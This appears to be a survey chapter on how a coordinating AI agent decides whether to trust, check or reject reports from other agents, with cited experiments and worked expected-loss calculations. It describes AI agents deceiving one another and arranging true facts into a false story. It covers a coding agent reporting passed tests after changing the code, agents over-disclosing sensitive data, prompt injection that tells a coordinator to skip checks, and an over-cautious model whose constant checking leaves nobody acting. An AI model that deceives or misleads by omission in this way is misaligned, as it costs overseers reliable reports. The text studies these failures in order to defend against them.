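Language models read short, invented scenarios about finance, property and medicine in which an adviser recommended an option. Each model rated how trustworthy the adviser was, how much the adviser stood to gain, and how good the option seemed. The researchers then used the first two ratings to calculate how good a rational listener would think the option was. The correlation between this calculation and the model's own rating of the option was between 0.79 and 0.91 for four leading non-reasoning models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and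 between 0.33 and 0.72 for three reasoning models.

Real advertisements were much harder. The three models tested had correlations below 0.2 on 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in every condition, to as much as 0.31. Being equally suspicious of every advertisement would not change a correlation, so the instruction seems to have made the models somewhat more selective, unlike many of the general warnings discussed earlier. The models also did better on short segments than on long ones, which contained more to distract them.

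These correlations measure how closely a model's conclusions fit its own ratings of trust and incentives. They don't show whether the ratings were right or the products were good. The models are also old now.

More capable models may be better at misleading others without being better at noticing when they are misled. In *The Traitors*, Curvo had a minority of agents secretly work against the rest. GPT-4o deceived others better than the other models tested, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, but was also unusually easy to deceive. Ten runs per model are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result is a reason to test the two abilities separately.

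### False conclusions from true statements

A reporter can mislead without stating anything false. Suppose the coding agent reports that all 214 tests passed at 14:05 and that no test has failed since. Both statements are true, but the agent changed the code at 14:30 and nobody has run the tests again. A coordinator that checks each statement will confirm both and still wrongly believe that the current version passed the tests.

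*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) studied a coordinated version of this. Colluding agents selected and arranged true posts about real news events to suggest a false story, and 14 models drew their own conclusions from the posts. On average, proprietary models accepted the false story 74.4% of the time and open-weight models 70.6%. The most resistant model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, accepted it 42.4% of the time. Asking two of the models to reason step by step made them slightly more likely to accept it, perhaps because it encouraged them to connect unrelated facts.

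Adding more readers didn't solve the problem. Majority votes still accepted the false story in well over half of cases, because all the readers had seen the same selection of facts. It helps if the coordinator starts from the claim it needs (this version passes all the tests) and looks for evidence of that specific claim, instead of letting the reporter choose which facts to present.

### Limiting what a false report can do

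A coordinator can first consider what the reporter gains if it is believed. An agent that gets credit for every task it marks as finished has a reason to say "done", so its report deserves less weight than the same report from an agent with nothing at stake. The builder can also change the incentive, for instance by giving credit only after an independent test run. But asking an agent about its motives only produces another unverified claim, and the coordinator may not be able to see the motive if an attacker controls the agent. Agents with shared goals also often misled each other, so the absence of a motive doesn't guarantee honesty.

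Capping what any one report can trigger limits the harm from deception even when the reporter's motive is unknown. Suppose the coordinator releases an important fix to a few users first, so that a deliberate flaw takes 20 hours to repair instead of 1,000. With one deceiver in 100 agents, the expected time lost by merging falls from 10.5 hours to 0.7. This is less than the 0.9 hours lost by doubting the report, so the coordinator can merge without knowing more about the agent. A cap also reduces the incentive to lie. If no single report can gain the agent more than 9v, an agent with δ = 0.9 does better by staying honest.

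The cap has to cover related reports together, or a deceiver can split one large lie into several small ones. The cap also slows honest work, and some actions, such as publishing a password, can't be done a little at a time.

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents disclose more sensitive information when they trust the agent asking for it. One agent held sensitive information, and another asked it for help with a task that needed only some of that information, such as a project's total payroll. The experiment set the first agent's trust in the second to low, medium or high. Across 1,488 conversations, higher trust generally made the agents more successful at their tasks but also more likely to disclose more than the task required. The rate of excessive disclosure rose from 12% at low trust to 50% at high trust with DeepSeek,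 and from 5% to 71% with Llama-3-8B.

Two defenses reduced Llama's excessive disclosure at high trust but increased it at low trust. Splitting the sensitive information between several agents cut the high-trust rate from 71% to 38% but raised the low-trust rate from 5% to 15%, because the agents had to exchange more messages. Adding a guardian agent to check disclosures brought the rates to 36% and 9%. Both defenses added messages and delay. Agents disclosed too much in 41% of unexpected or urgent requests, but in only 20% of impersonation attempts, which were easier to recognize. A builder should therefore limit what an agent may disclose when a colleague says a request is urgent, as well as when a message looks hostile.

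A report can also contain instructions, such as a line telling the coordinator to skip its usual checks. The coordinator should treat these as part of the message's content and never as orders. This is difficult for a language model, which reads its builder's instructions and the reporter's text in the same stream. Attackers exploit this by placing instructions in material that an agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. Xu and colleagues cite a benchmark of 97 tasks and 629 security tests in which such attacks considerably reduced agents' performance and exposed the limits of isolating untrusted material.

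It is safer not to depend on the model's judgment. A program can extract a few fixed items from a report, such as the version tested and the number of failures, and pass only those to the coordinator. Separate software can restrict the coordinator's actions regardless of what the coordinator believes. These measures prevent anyone from using a report to give the coordinator orders, but the reported number of failures can still be false.

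The last defense is confirmation from a source the reporter can't influence. Wolitzky describes how a receiver can get two self-interested reporters to tell the truth. The receiver asks each separately and, if they disagree, does something neither wants, such as rejecting the fix. If each expects the other to tell the truth, neither can gain by lying. But the method fails if the two can agree on a lie beforehand, and it can't correct a mistake that both make. A test that the coordinator controls avoids both problems.

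### Why agreement among agents doesn't make a claim true

In computer science, the Byzantine generals problem is how a group can reach agreement when some members may send false or contradictory messages. The classic result is that, without signed messages, agreement requires more than three times as many agents as there are faulty ones. A group therefore needs at least four agents to tolerate one faulty agent, and at least seven to tolerate two.

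With only three agents, the honest ones can't always tell which one is faulty. Suppose a testing agent tells the coordinator that the tests passed, and a reviewing agent says the testing agent told it they failed. The coordinator receives the same two messages whether the testing agent gave different answers or the reviewing agent is misquoting it. A fourth agent lets the honest ones compare the messages they received and settle the matter by majority. Unforgeable signatures remove the need for a fourth agent, because the reviewing agent would have to produce the signed message it claims to have received.

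The result guarantees that the honest agents all settle on the same answer, and that if the original sender is honest, they settle on what it reported. That report could still be wrong. If an honest testing agent ran the tests on the wrong version, every honest agent will agree on its mistaken report. The bound also assumes a limit on how many agents are faulty, which is hard to justify when they all run on the same model and one misleading document could affect them all.

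Additional honest agents don't help much either if they have no evidence of their own. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, a single deceptive agent that held a key piece of evidence substantially reduced a group's ability to work out the facts. Adding observers without first-hand evidence made the group less likely to agree on the false answer, but the group became uncertain rather than finding the correct one. That uncertainty at least gives a coordinator a reason to go back to the original evidence.

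## Deciding whether to check a report before acting on it

Checking a report against the original evidence takes time, and a coordinator that checked every report would gain little from delegating the work. Whether a check is worth the time depends on how likely the report is to be false, how likely the check is to reveal this, and how much harm a false report would do.

### When a check pays for itself

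Suppose the coordinator is about to release a fix to customers, and a broken fix would take 50 hours to put right. It can first run the tests itself, which takes 2 hours and catches 80% of false reports. If it would otherwise rely on the report, it should check when

chance the report is false × chance the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check

"The fix passes all tests" has its usual 10% chance of being false, so a check saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 50, or 4 hours on average, and costs 2. The coordinator should check. If a reporter's track record suggests that only 3% of its reports are false, a check saves 1.2 hours, and the coordinator should believe the report. The break-even point is

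threshold = cost of the check ÷ (catch rate × loss avoided) = 2 ÷ (0.8 × 50) = 5%

For the ordinary merge in earlier examples, where a broken fix wastes five hours, the same check would save only 24 minutes and would not be worth running. The time counted for a check should include the delay to agents waiting for the result, since teams can also fail by checking constantly.

The rule also helps to choose between checks. A more thorough test run that catches 95% of false reports would save another 0.1 × 0.15 × 50 hours, so it is worth at most 45 extra minutes.

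The coordinator can also reject a report without checking it. Suppose holding back a sound fix loses 20 hours. The table shows the expected hours lost under each option.

| Chance the report is false | Rely on it | Check it first | Reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 19.4 |
| 10% | 5 | 3 | 18 |
| 40% | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| 70% | 35 | 9 | 6 |

Checking is the best option when the chance that a report is false is between 5% and 60%. The coding agent's claims to have found the cause of an intermittent bug are false 70% of the time, so under these assumptions the coordinator should reject them without checking.

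*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to what an agent remembers from earlier sessions. An agent might safely use a sixty-day-old address to send routine documents, but should confirm the same address before shipping something valuable. The paper proves that raising the stakes can move an agent from relying on a memory, to checking it, to rejecting it without checking, even if the agent's belief in it stays the same. With a 10% chance that the report is false, the coordinator should rely on it if a broken fix would waste less than 25 hours, and check it if the loss would be between 25 and 800 hours. Above 800 hours, it should reject the report without checking, because 2.2% of the reports that pass the check are still false, and that risk plus the time spent checking outweighs the delay from rejecting the report.

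In a simulated environment, Wang and colleagues' system spent 33.9% less on checks than a static policy with the same information, and neither allowed any harmful actions. A policy that checked everything spent 62% more than their system and still allowed harmful actions, probably because some facts couldn't be checked and some checks were unreliable.

### Checks that raise false alarms

Some checks also flag true reports. If the coordinator then rejects a sound fix, it loses 20 hours, so the rule becomes

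chance false × catch rate × loss avoided > cost of the check + chance true × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

If the check flags 5% of true reports, the threshold for checking rises from 5% to 7.3%, so the coordinator should still check a report with a 10% chance of being false. If it flags 15% of true reports, the threshold rises to 11.6%, so the coordinator should rely on that report without checking it.

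When a check takes few resources, false alarms can be its main drawback. Even if Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector took no resources to run, the coordinator should not use it to reject reports with less than a 1% chance of being false. It flags only 2.2% of faithful claims, but when so few reports are false, rejecting those faithful claims would do more harm than catching the false ones would prevent.

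False alarms waste less time if the coordinator responds to a flag by looking again. If a second look takes 3 hours and settles whether the report is correct, the 11.6% threshold falls to about 6%. A second look is especially useful when the first check is crude. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) failed to confirm four of ten fixes that an agent had declared complete, but in all four cases the code they were looking for existed somewhere in the system.

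Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to test a patient, treat without testing, or do neither. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Testing is worthwhile above the lower one, and the doctor should treat without a test above the higher one. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports estimates for hospital patients with HIV who may have tuberculosis. For a stable patient, a particular test is useful if the probability of tuberculosis is between 8.2% and 97%. For an unstable patient, whom a missed diagnosis would harm more, the range is 0.08% to 23%. Outside the range, the result could not change the treatment. An expensive or harmful test may not be worth doing even at some probabilities inside the range.

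### Why a check must be able to change the decision

Stanford's teaching slide *Value-of-Information* defines the value of information as how much better a decision-maker can expect to do with an extra piece of information than without it. The value is zero if the decision will be the same either way.

Before the check, the coordinator thinks the report has a 10% chance of being false. The check has an 8% chance of catching a falsehood, which would raise that figure to 100%, and a 92% chance of passing the report, which would lower it to 2.2%. The average of these outcomes, 0.08 × 100% + 0.92 × 2.2%, is still 10%. If the coordinator would release the fix whatever the result, its expected loss is therefore still 5 hours, plus the 2 hours the check took. The check helps only in the 8% of cases where it changes the coordinator's decision. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent would therefore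 never check anything if it scored checks by how far they reduced the expected loss of an action it had already chosen.

A check can be useless even when a report has a 50% chance of being false. If the coordinator is going to replace the whole module tomorrow, and today's fix will never reach a customer, it gains nothing by checking. A check can also be too inaccurate to change the decision. Suppose a check catches 80% of false reports but flags 10% of true ones, and the coordinator uses it on the reporter that is wrong 3% of the time. A flag would raise the chance that the report is false to only 20%. Relying on the report is better than rejecting it until that chance reaches 29%, so the coordinator would release the fix anyway.

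The same applies to information about agents' tools. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) shows that knowing whether a tool has degraded is worth nothing if the best level of checking is the same either way.

Two checks can be valuable together even if neither is valuable alone. If the coordinator will release a fix only after confirming both that the tests passed and that they ran on the right version, confirming just one can't lead to a release. Wang and colleagues' system therefore looks two checks ahead when no single check seems worthwhile.

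### Checks that teach something about the reporter

A check that takes more time than it saves on the current report may still improve later decisions. Suppose a new coding agent has a 90% chance of being careful, with 1% of its reports false, and a 10% chance of being careless, with 30% false. On average, 3.9% of its reports will be false, which is below the 5% threshold for checking. Checking one report would take 2 hours and save an average of 1.56, a net loss of 0.44 hours.

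But if the check catches a false report, the chance that the agent is careless rises from 10% to 77%, and its next report has a 23% chance of being false. Checking that next report would save a net 7.3 hours. Since the first check has a 3.1% chance of catching a false report, it saves another 0.23 hours for each later report, enough to make it worthwhile if the agent will send at least two more. This calculation assumes that the later fixes have the same stakes and that the coordinator wouldn't otherwise find out about a broken fix in time to adjust.

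Checking a report tends to be worth more early in a long job than near the end, when few decisions remain for the check to improve.

### Random spot checks

When the coordinator expects many reports from the same agent, it can check a random sample of them. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* examines this method for projects that divide a large calculation among volunteers' computers, some of which may return false results on purpose. Having several computers do each task and comparing their answers at least doubles the work, while spot-checking a tenth of the results adds only about 11%. When a check catches a false result, the system discards everything that computer has submitted, so each check also helps protect against false results that nobody examined. A computer gains credibility as it passes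 checks.

In the hardest case Sarmenta simulated, a fifth of the computers were saboteurs. By extrapolation, voting alone would have needed more than 32 times the original work to reduce errors to one in a million. Combining voting with spot checks needed only about three times the original work.

The number of checks needed to expose a pattern of false reports doesn't depend on how many reports there are. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, use this fact to audit companies that might secretly serve customers a cheaper model than the one they paid for. In the coordinator's terms, their formula is

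checks needed = log(acceptable chance of missing everything) ÷ log(1 − share false × catch rate)

If 10% of an agent's reports are false and each check catches 80% of false reports, 36 random checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether the agent has sent 1,000 reports or a million. If only one report in 1,000 is false, the coordinator needs about 3,700 checks for the same chance. Spot checks can therefore reveal that an agent often sends false reports, but they are poor at preventing a rare disaster, especially when the agent is lying and adapts to the checking rule, so a high-stakes report needs its own check.

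Whether checks should come at random times depends on their purpose. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that inspects a firm whose quality changes over time. Announced inspections let the firm work hard just beforehand and relax afterwards. If the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm working hard, it should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment. If it mainly wants information, it should inspect on a schedule, because an inspection soon after the last one reveals little. If it wants both, it should wait a fixed period after each inspection, and may then inspect at random.

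The argument for random timing assumes that the firm cares about its reputation. A coding agent that starts each session afresh may have no reputation to protect. If so, its builder can do most checks when there is something to learn, such as after a model update.

The coordinator can also check a random sample of the claims within a report. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), the receiver audits a message with a fixed probability and, if it does, checks a random selection of the kinds of claim in it. A coding agent that doesn't know whether the coordinator will check its test count, its version number or its list of changed files has a reason to get all three right.

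### How well language models decide when to check

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether language models make these choices well. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with unreliable partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner or pay for a safer alternative. Each scenario states the costs, the partners' chances of success, and how those chances may change, so Chu and Huang could calculate which choice had the lowest expected total cost at each decision, taking into account the value of what the model would learn for later decisions.

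In one scenario, a model has three jobs and can either delegate each one to a partner or pay for a guaranteed backup. There is a 70% chance that the partner is good at the relevant kind of work. If it is, it succeeds 90% of the time, and if not, 30%. A success on the first job raises the 70% to 87.5%, but a software change then makes that evidence less reliable, and the figure falls to 72.5%. That gives the partner a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the last job, which is of the same kind. Failure would cost 12, so delegating that job has an expected cost of 3.18, slightly less than the 3.5 for a backup. If the first job had failed, delegating the last would have an expected cost of 5.88, and the backup would be better.

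The table shows how often each of the seven models chose optimally at all three stages, and what it chose first in three groups of scenarios. Testing a partner was worthwhile in 42 scenarios but not in another 32. In the other 15, the model could learn about a partner through its ordinary work by accepting a slightly worse immediate outcome.

| Model | Optimal at all three stages | Needless tests (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) | Chose to learn through work (of 15) |
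|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 3 |

Requiring three optimal choices in a row is a strict standard. Sonnet, for example, averaged 85.0% on individual decisions. DeepSeek and Qwen also lost some scenarios because the scoring program couldn't read their replies.

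Needless testing was much more common than skipping useful tests. In 61 of the 108 needless tests, the result could not have reduced later costs at all. All but one of the needless tests were on a partner that was certain to stay, when another might be replaced. These tests may have seemed attractive because their results would remain relevant, but they weren't worth their cost.

In one of these scenarios, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source before relying on it. The expected total cost is 10.009 without the test and 10.262 with it. Excluding the fee, the cost with the test is 9.962, so the test reduces later losses by only 0.046, less than a sixth of the fee. Sol skipped the test, but the other six models bought it. After the source passed, Gemini made the best choice at each later stage, so someone who looked only at the outcome would probably have missed that buying the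 test was a mistake.

Some models overlooked information they could have gained from ordinary work. In a route-planning scenario, a model could reserve the routes suggested by two advisers, at an immediate expected cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser, at 1.860. Reserving both reveals only whether at least one route worked, while relying on one adviser reveals whether that adviser was right. Knowing this improves later decisions enough to reduce the total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet and Haiku reserved both routes, the option with the lower immediate cost.

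Chu and Huang compared seven of the 15 scenarios with versions in which the model could get feedback by buying an audit. Sonnet made the best first choice in all seven audit versions and in none of the originals, so its problem was not a general reluctance to pay for information. A builder who counted only how often Sonnet ran checks would miss its poor choices in the original scenarios.

Models could also react to evidence in the right direction but go too far. In another scenario, the best choice was to keep a standard contract after a partner passed a quality check and to switch to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose too much protection in both cases, using the performance contract after a pass and an even more protective one after a failure.

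### Why exact probabilities helped only sometimes

A model might choose badly because it misjudges its partner or because it misjudges how to respond. To separate these causes, Chu and Huang repeated 24 of the scenarios and gave the models the exact probability of each possible state of their partners, updated after every result. Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Haiku corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones. These comparisons cover only decisions that followed identical histories.

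The probabilities could correct a mistaken belief about a partner, but they didn't include what each action would cost over the rest of the job. In the archive scenario, a model that knew exactly how reliable the source was would still have to work out that the test saves 0.046, which explains why some errors remained. Chu and Huang didn't test why correct decisions turned into wrong ones. The added figures may have distracted the models from the costs, or the changes may be partly chance, since each model went through each scenario only once.

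Supplying probabilities helped much more in *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) than it did for Chu and Huang's models. A small model, Qwen3-8B, had to find a prize in one of three boxes. It could check a box, which shrank the eventual reward, or commit to one. With the probabilities for each box, it followed the best policy in 94% of games, compared with 23% without them. With its reasoning switched off, it did so in only 20% of games even with the probabilities. The benefit was probably larger than in Chu and Huang's results because the best policy in the box game only requires comparing one probability with one number, and because the model couldn't work out the probabilities itself, whereas Chu and Huang's models could already calculate theirs from the stated rules.

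### When the coordinator has to estimate the numbers

Each scenario in Chu and Huang's benchmark states its rules and costs, so the benchmark can't show how well a model would decide when to check reports in real work. A deployed coordinator has to estimate the chance that a report is false, the catch rate of its check and the loss from a mistake. Sol's 96.9% measures only how well it uses the right numbers once it has them. The coordinator may also work with the same agent over far more than three decisions.

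Ding and colleagues' results suggest that a model has difficulty estimating the probabilities it needs to decide whether to check. When Qwen3-8B estimated its chance of answering a factual question correctly without looking anything up, it was off by about 62 percentage points on average. A correction based on past results cut the gap to about 3 points. In a programming task, the model always tested a file's format before running its code, whatever the test cost, even after training that rewarded it for saving money. With estimated probabilities, it adjusted its testing to the price, but its average reward after training rose only from 0.259 to 0.268.

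Once the coordinator has estimates, a short program can apply the rule more reliably than most of the models Chu and Huang tested. The estimates only need to be accurate enough to settle the decision. If the coordinator knows that its two-hour check catches between 50% and 90% of false reports, the threshold is between 4.4% and 8%. A report with a 10% chance of being false is worth checking across that range, so measuring the catch rate more precisely would not change the decision. For a reporter that is wrong 6% of the time, the check is worthwhile only if it catches more than two-thirds of false reports, so a better estimate could change the decision.

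## Responding to a false report, and what lasting suspicion costs

Suppose an agent reports that "the fix passes all tests" and a check shows that this was false. The coordinator can send the work back, but it also has to decide how much to believe the next report, from this agent or from others. That decision depends on why the report was false.

### Finding out what went wrong

A false report can come from an honest error, deceit, or a change to the message on its way to the coordinator. Each cause calls for a different response.

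| Cause | Evidence for it | What to doubt | What should restore belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The log fits the claim, but the agent tested an old version | Reports of this kind, from any agent that could make the same mistake | Correct reports of the same kind, each checked |
| Deceit | The agent altered the log or hid failures it had seen | Everything the agent has reported | A change in who controls the agent or what it can gain |
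| Corruption in transit | The message that arrived differs from the one the agent sent | Whatever relayed the message | Messages that arrive unaltered |

A log rarely proves deceit, because an agent that hid two failures and an agent that overlooked them can leave the same record. Suppose one false report in 20 is deliberate, and deliberate ones are ten times as likely as accidental ones to come with an altered log. An altered log then raises the odds of deceit from 1:19 to 10:19, a probability of only 34%, though that is still ample reason to keep the agent away from important code.

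When one agent uses another's work, it is easy to blame the wrong one for a mistake. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly found that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried through to the final answer. The paper's method checks whether each agent that receives another's output introduced, repeated or repaired an error. Adding these findings made a model 2.4–3.4 percentage points more accurate at locating the decisive mistake. A map of which steps depended on which helped only sometimes.

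Even good models often blame the wrong agent. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, had Claude Opus 5 investigate failed runs with tools for tracing how errors spread. For teams assembled by software, the model named the right agent 71.2% of the time and the exact step 55.2% of the time. For hand-designed teams, the figures were 63.8% and 29.3%. One reason, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), is that an agent can fail silently because of an early decision whose effects appear many steps later.

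Better records make it easier to identify which agent caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models that saw only what each agent had written named the agent at fault 54% of the time and the faulty step 17% of the time. Models that also saw what each agent had received, and how the system was set up, reached 66% and 30%. The benchmark assigns blame for an invented fact to a later verifier if catching it was the verifier's job. That is useful for repairing a team, but a track record should still count the false report against the agent that made it.

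When the coordinator is unsure which agent to blame, it can record part of a failure. For the coding agent with 18 right reports and 2 wrong ones, one more whole failure would stop the coordinator from merging its fixes. If the coordinator is only 70% sure the agent was at fault, it can add 0.7 of a failure instead. The odds are then 19:3.7, or about 5.1:1, which is just enough to keep merging.

### How far suspicion should spread

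After a false report, the coordinator should also doubt other reports that could be false for the same reason. Suppose 10% of reports are normally false, and there is a 60% chance that this one was caused by a bad setting on a test machine. Suppose also that the bad setting would make half of the reports based on that machine false. Another agent's report from the same machine then has a 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%, chance of being false, while its report from a different machine still has a 10% chance. The coordinator should hold back every fix tested on the suspect machine, whichever agent reported it, until somebody has examined the setting.

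An error can also be specific to a kind of task. If a coding agent falsely claims to have reviewed every file, that is little reason to doubt its reports of test results, which rest on a different kind of evidence. It is a stronger reason to doubt file reviews by other copies of the same model, because those copies may stop early for the same reason.

### Where language models direct their suspicion

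Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured how models respond to a partner's failures. In Chen's game, four agents must enter a four-part password to escape a room. Each agent knows one arithmetic puzzle, whose answer is one part of the password. For the other parts, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see and solve another puzzle, or volunteer a password. If the password is right, all surviving agents escape with their remaining coins. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random.

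Three of the four agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script, so Chen controlled when it was wrong. Nobody told the other agents when D made a mistake, but they could infer it if somebody solved D's puzzle and got a different answer, or if a volunteer died.

An agent that relies on D's answer without checking it risks its life, so fewer checks indicate more trust. Because some models check often whatever their partners do, Chen compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which carried nothing over between games. The table shows the average number of checks per game and the share of those checks that were on D's puzzle, counting only games in which D was right.

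| Model | Checks, no memory | Checks, D always right | Checks, D wrong in first game only | Share aimed at D, no memory | Share aimed at D, D wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
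| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

The first four models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when D was always right. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checking by about 40%, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that drop could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed how much it checked.

After D's single failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro focused their checks on D, while Opus and Sonnet spread theirs across the whole team. Gemini 3.1 Pro also went back to checking as much as it did without memory. Chen describes Opus and Sonnet as rechecking everyone, but Sonnet made no more checks than it did with a perfect partner, so one early failure seems to have had little effect on it.

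The difference between the two pairs of models shrank when D failed more than once. After failures in the first two games, Opus aimed 53% of its checks at D and Sonnet 57%. When D was right for three games and then failed twice, Sonnet's checks rose to 2.87 per game and, judging by the published averages, most of the extra checks went to D. Opus's checks rose to 2.51 per game, and more than half of the extra ones went to agents that had never been wrong.

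Targeting D was the better response in this game because D was the only agent with scripted mistakes and the puzzles were easy. But an agent that knows only that a volunteer died can't tell which part of the password was wrong, so rechecking everything is reasonable. A coordinator with logs can usually narrow down the cause before rechecking other agents' work.

### Whether failures close together deserve more suspicion

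Chen also varied the timing of two failures. When they came in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D. When they came in games 1 and 5, it aimed 24% at D, about the same as after a single failure. The figures for Opus were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly differed, so the timing mainly changed whom these models checked.

Chen points out that an agent that only counted failures would not behave like this, because the count is the same in both cases and the spread-out failures include a more recent one. Chen suggests that the agents remember earlier games as a short story, in which two failures in a row, but not two scattered ones, become "D is unreliable."

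Counting is the right method only if each failure is independent of the last. Suppose instead that an agent is either working, with 2% of its reports false, or broken, with 50% false. After each report, a working agent has a 4% chance of breaking and a broken one has a 20% chance of recovering. In the long run the agent is broken a sixth of the time, and 10% of its reports are false, the same rate as the coding agent's. If its first two reports are false, Bayes' rule gives a 79% chance that it is broken when it makes its next report. If three correct reports separate the two failures, the chance is 66%. Some extra suspicion after two failures in a row is therefore reasonable.

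On the same assumptions, though, the extra suspicion should soon disappear. Over the last three of Chen's 11 games, the chance that the agent is broken would average 7% after the early pair of failures and 11% after the spread-out ones. But after the early pair, Opus still aimed 55% of its checks at D in those three games. That seems more than the clustering of failures can justify, although Chen ran each of these conditions only ten times per model.

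Real agents' failures do seem to cluster, partly because of what stays in their context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem along with a wrong attempt at solving it, and told them to verify the attempt first. Performance typically fell by 10–20% compared with a fresh start. On one set of competition problems, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 81.7% for GPT-5 and from 51.9% to 18.8% for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. Telling the models that the attempt was wrong didn't restore their accuracy, and in a number puzzle their new solutions still resembled the wrong one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models also made more mistakes in long tasks after seeing their own earlier ones, and that this affected larger models too.

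After a false report, the coordinator may do better to give the job to a fresh copy of the agent than to ask the same one to try again. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, they became less accurate, while majority votes among independent attempts became more accurate. The coordinator can tell the fresh copy which test failed and leave out the failed attempt. If the old context caused the failure, the fresh copy's reports also deserve more belief than those of the agent it replaces.

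### What should restore trust

In Chen's game, models began checking a partner with a clean record less within a few games, but they were slower to do so for one that had failed at the start. Most models hadn't returned to their lowest level of checking by the eleventh game. They also differed in how much a good start affected their checking. In the last three games, Opus aimed a smaller share of its checks at a partner that had been reliable before failing twice than at one that had failed twice at the start (39% against 55%). GPT-5.1 did the opposite (92% against 82%). A builder who wants predictable recovery therefore has to set the rule for when checking decreases.

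For honest errors, the track record can supply that rule. If one failure lowers a new coding agent's estimated reliability from 90% to 60%, as in the earlier example, the agent needs five checked, correct reports in a row before its odds pass the 5:1 needed for a merge. Those reports should be of the same kind and have similar stakes. An agent with 180 right reports and 20 wrong ones would stay well above 5:1 after another failure, so it wouldn't need any further correct reports to qualify.

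The same rule would be a mistake after deceit, because a patient deceiver can be honest about minor fixes. The builder has to remove the cause of the deceit, for instance by shutting out an attacker or no longer rewarding the agent for saying "done". Until then, the builder can keep the agent's access limited.

An apology alone should not restore an agent's trust in another agent, although it can restore some of people's trust in a robot. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people's trust in a robot that delivered building materials fell from 76.5 to 57.0 after it failed. When the robot apologized with a sad face, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss before the robot had performed any better. In an information-gathering task, the apology recovered 38% of the loss. A language model can apologize whether or not its next report will be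 true. If the coding agent explains that it tested the wrong version, the coordinator can check that explanation and ask for the version number in future reports.

### What it costs never to trust

Gemini 2.5 Flash's results show how badly constant checking can turn out. The table covers all the conditions in which D sometimes failed, and uses Chen's figures to break down agents' outcomes by survival and cause of death.

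| Model | Checks per game | Survived | Died because nobody acted | Died from a wrong password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.87 | 84.4% | 10.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.71 | 83.6% | 12.3% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.75 | 83.4% | 13.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.91 | 74.5% | 19.9% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.31 | 74.0% | 21.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.61 | 43.8% | 55.6% | 0.6% |

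Flash had the lowest survival rate even though it checked the most. Its caution protected it from wrong passwords, which killed 0.6% of its agents compared with 3–6% for the other models. But it volunteered a password only about half as often as GPT-5.1, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody acted.

These numbers don't prove that checking caused the inaction. Flash was a weaker model, which may explain both its excessive checking and its hesitation. Delay is also unusually harmful in this game, because a single round without a volunteer kills somebody, whereas a coordinator that waits for another test run usually loses only time. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, D never reacted to the other agents, and each result with a reliable partner comes from only five runs. All six models have since been superseded.

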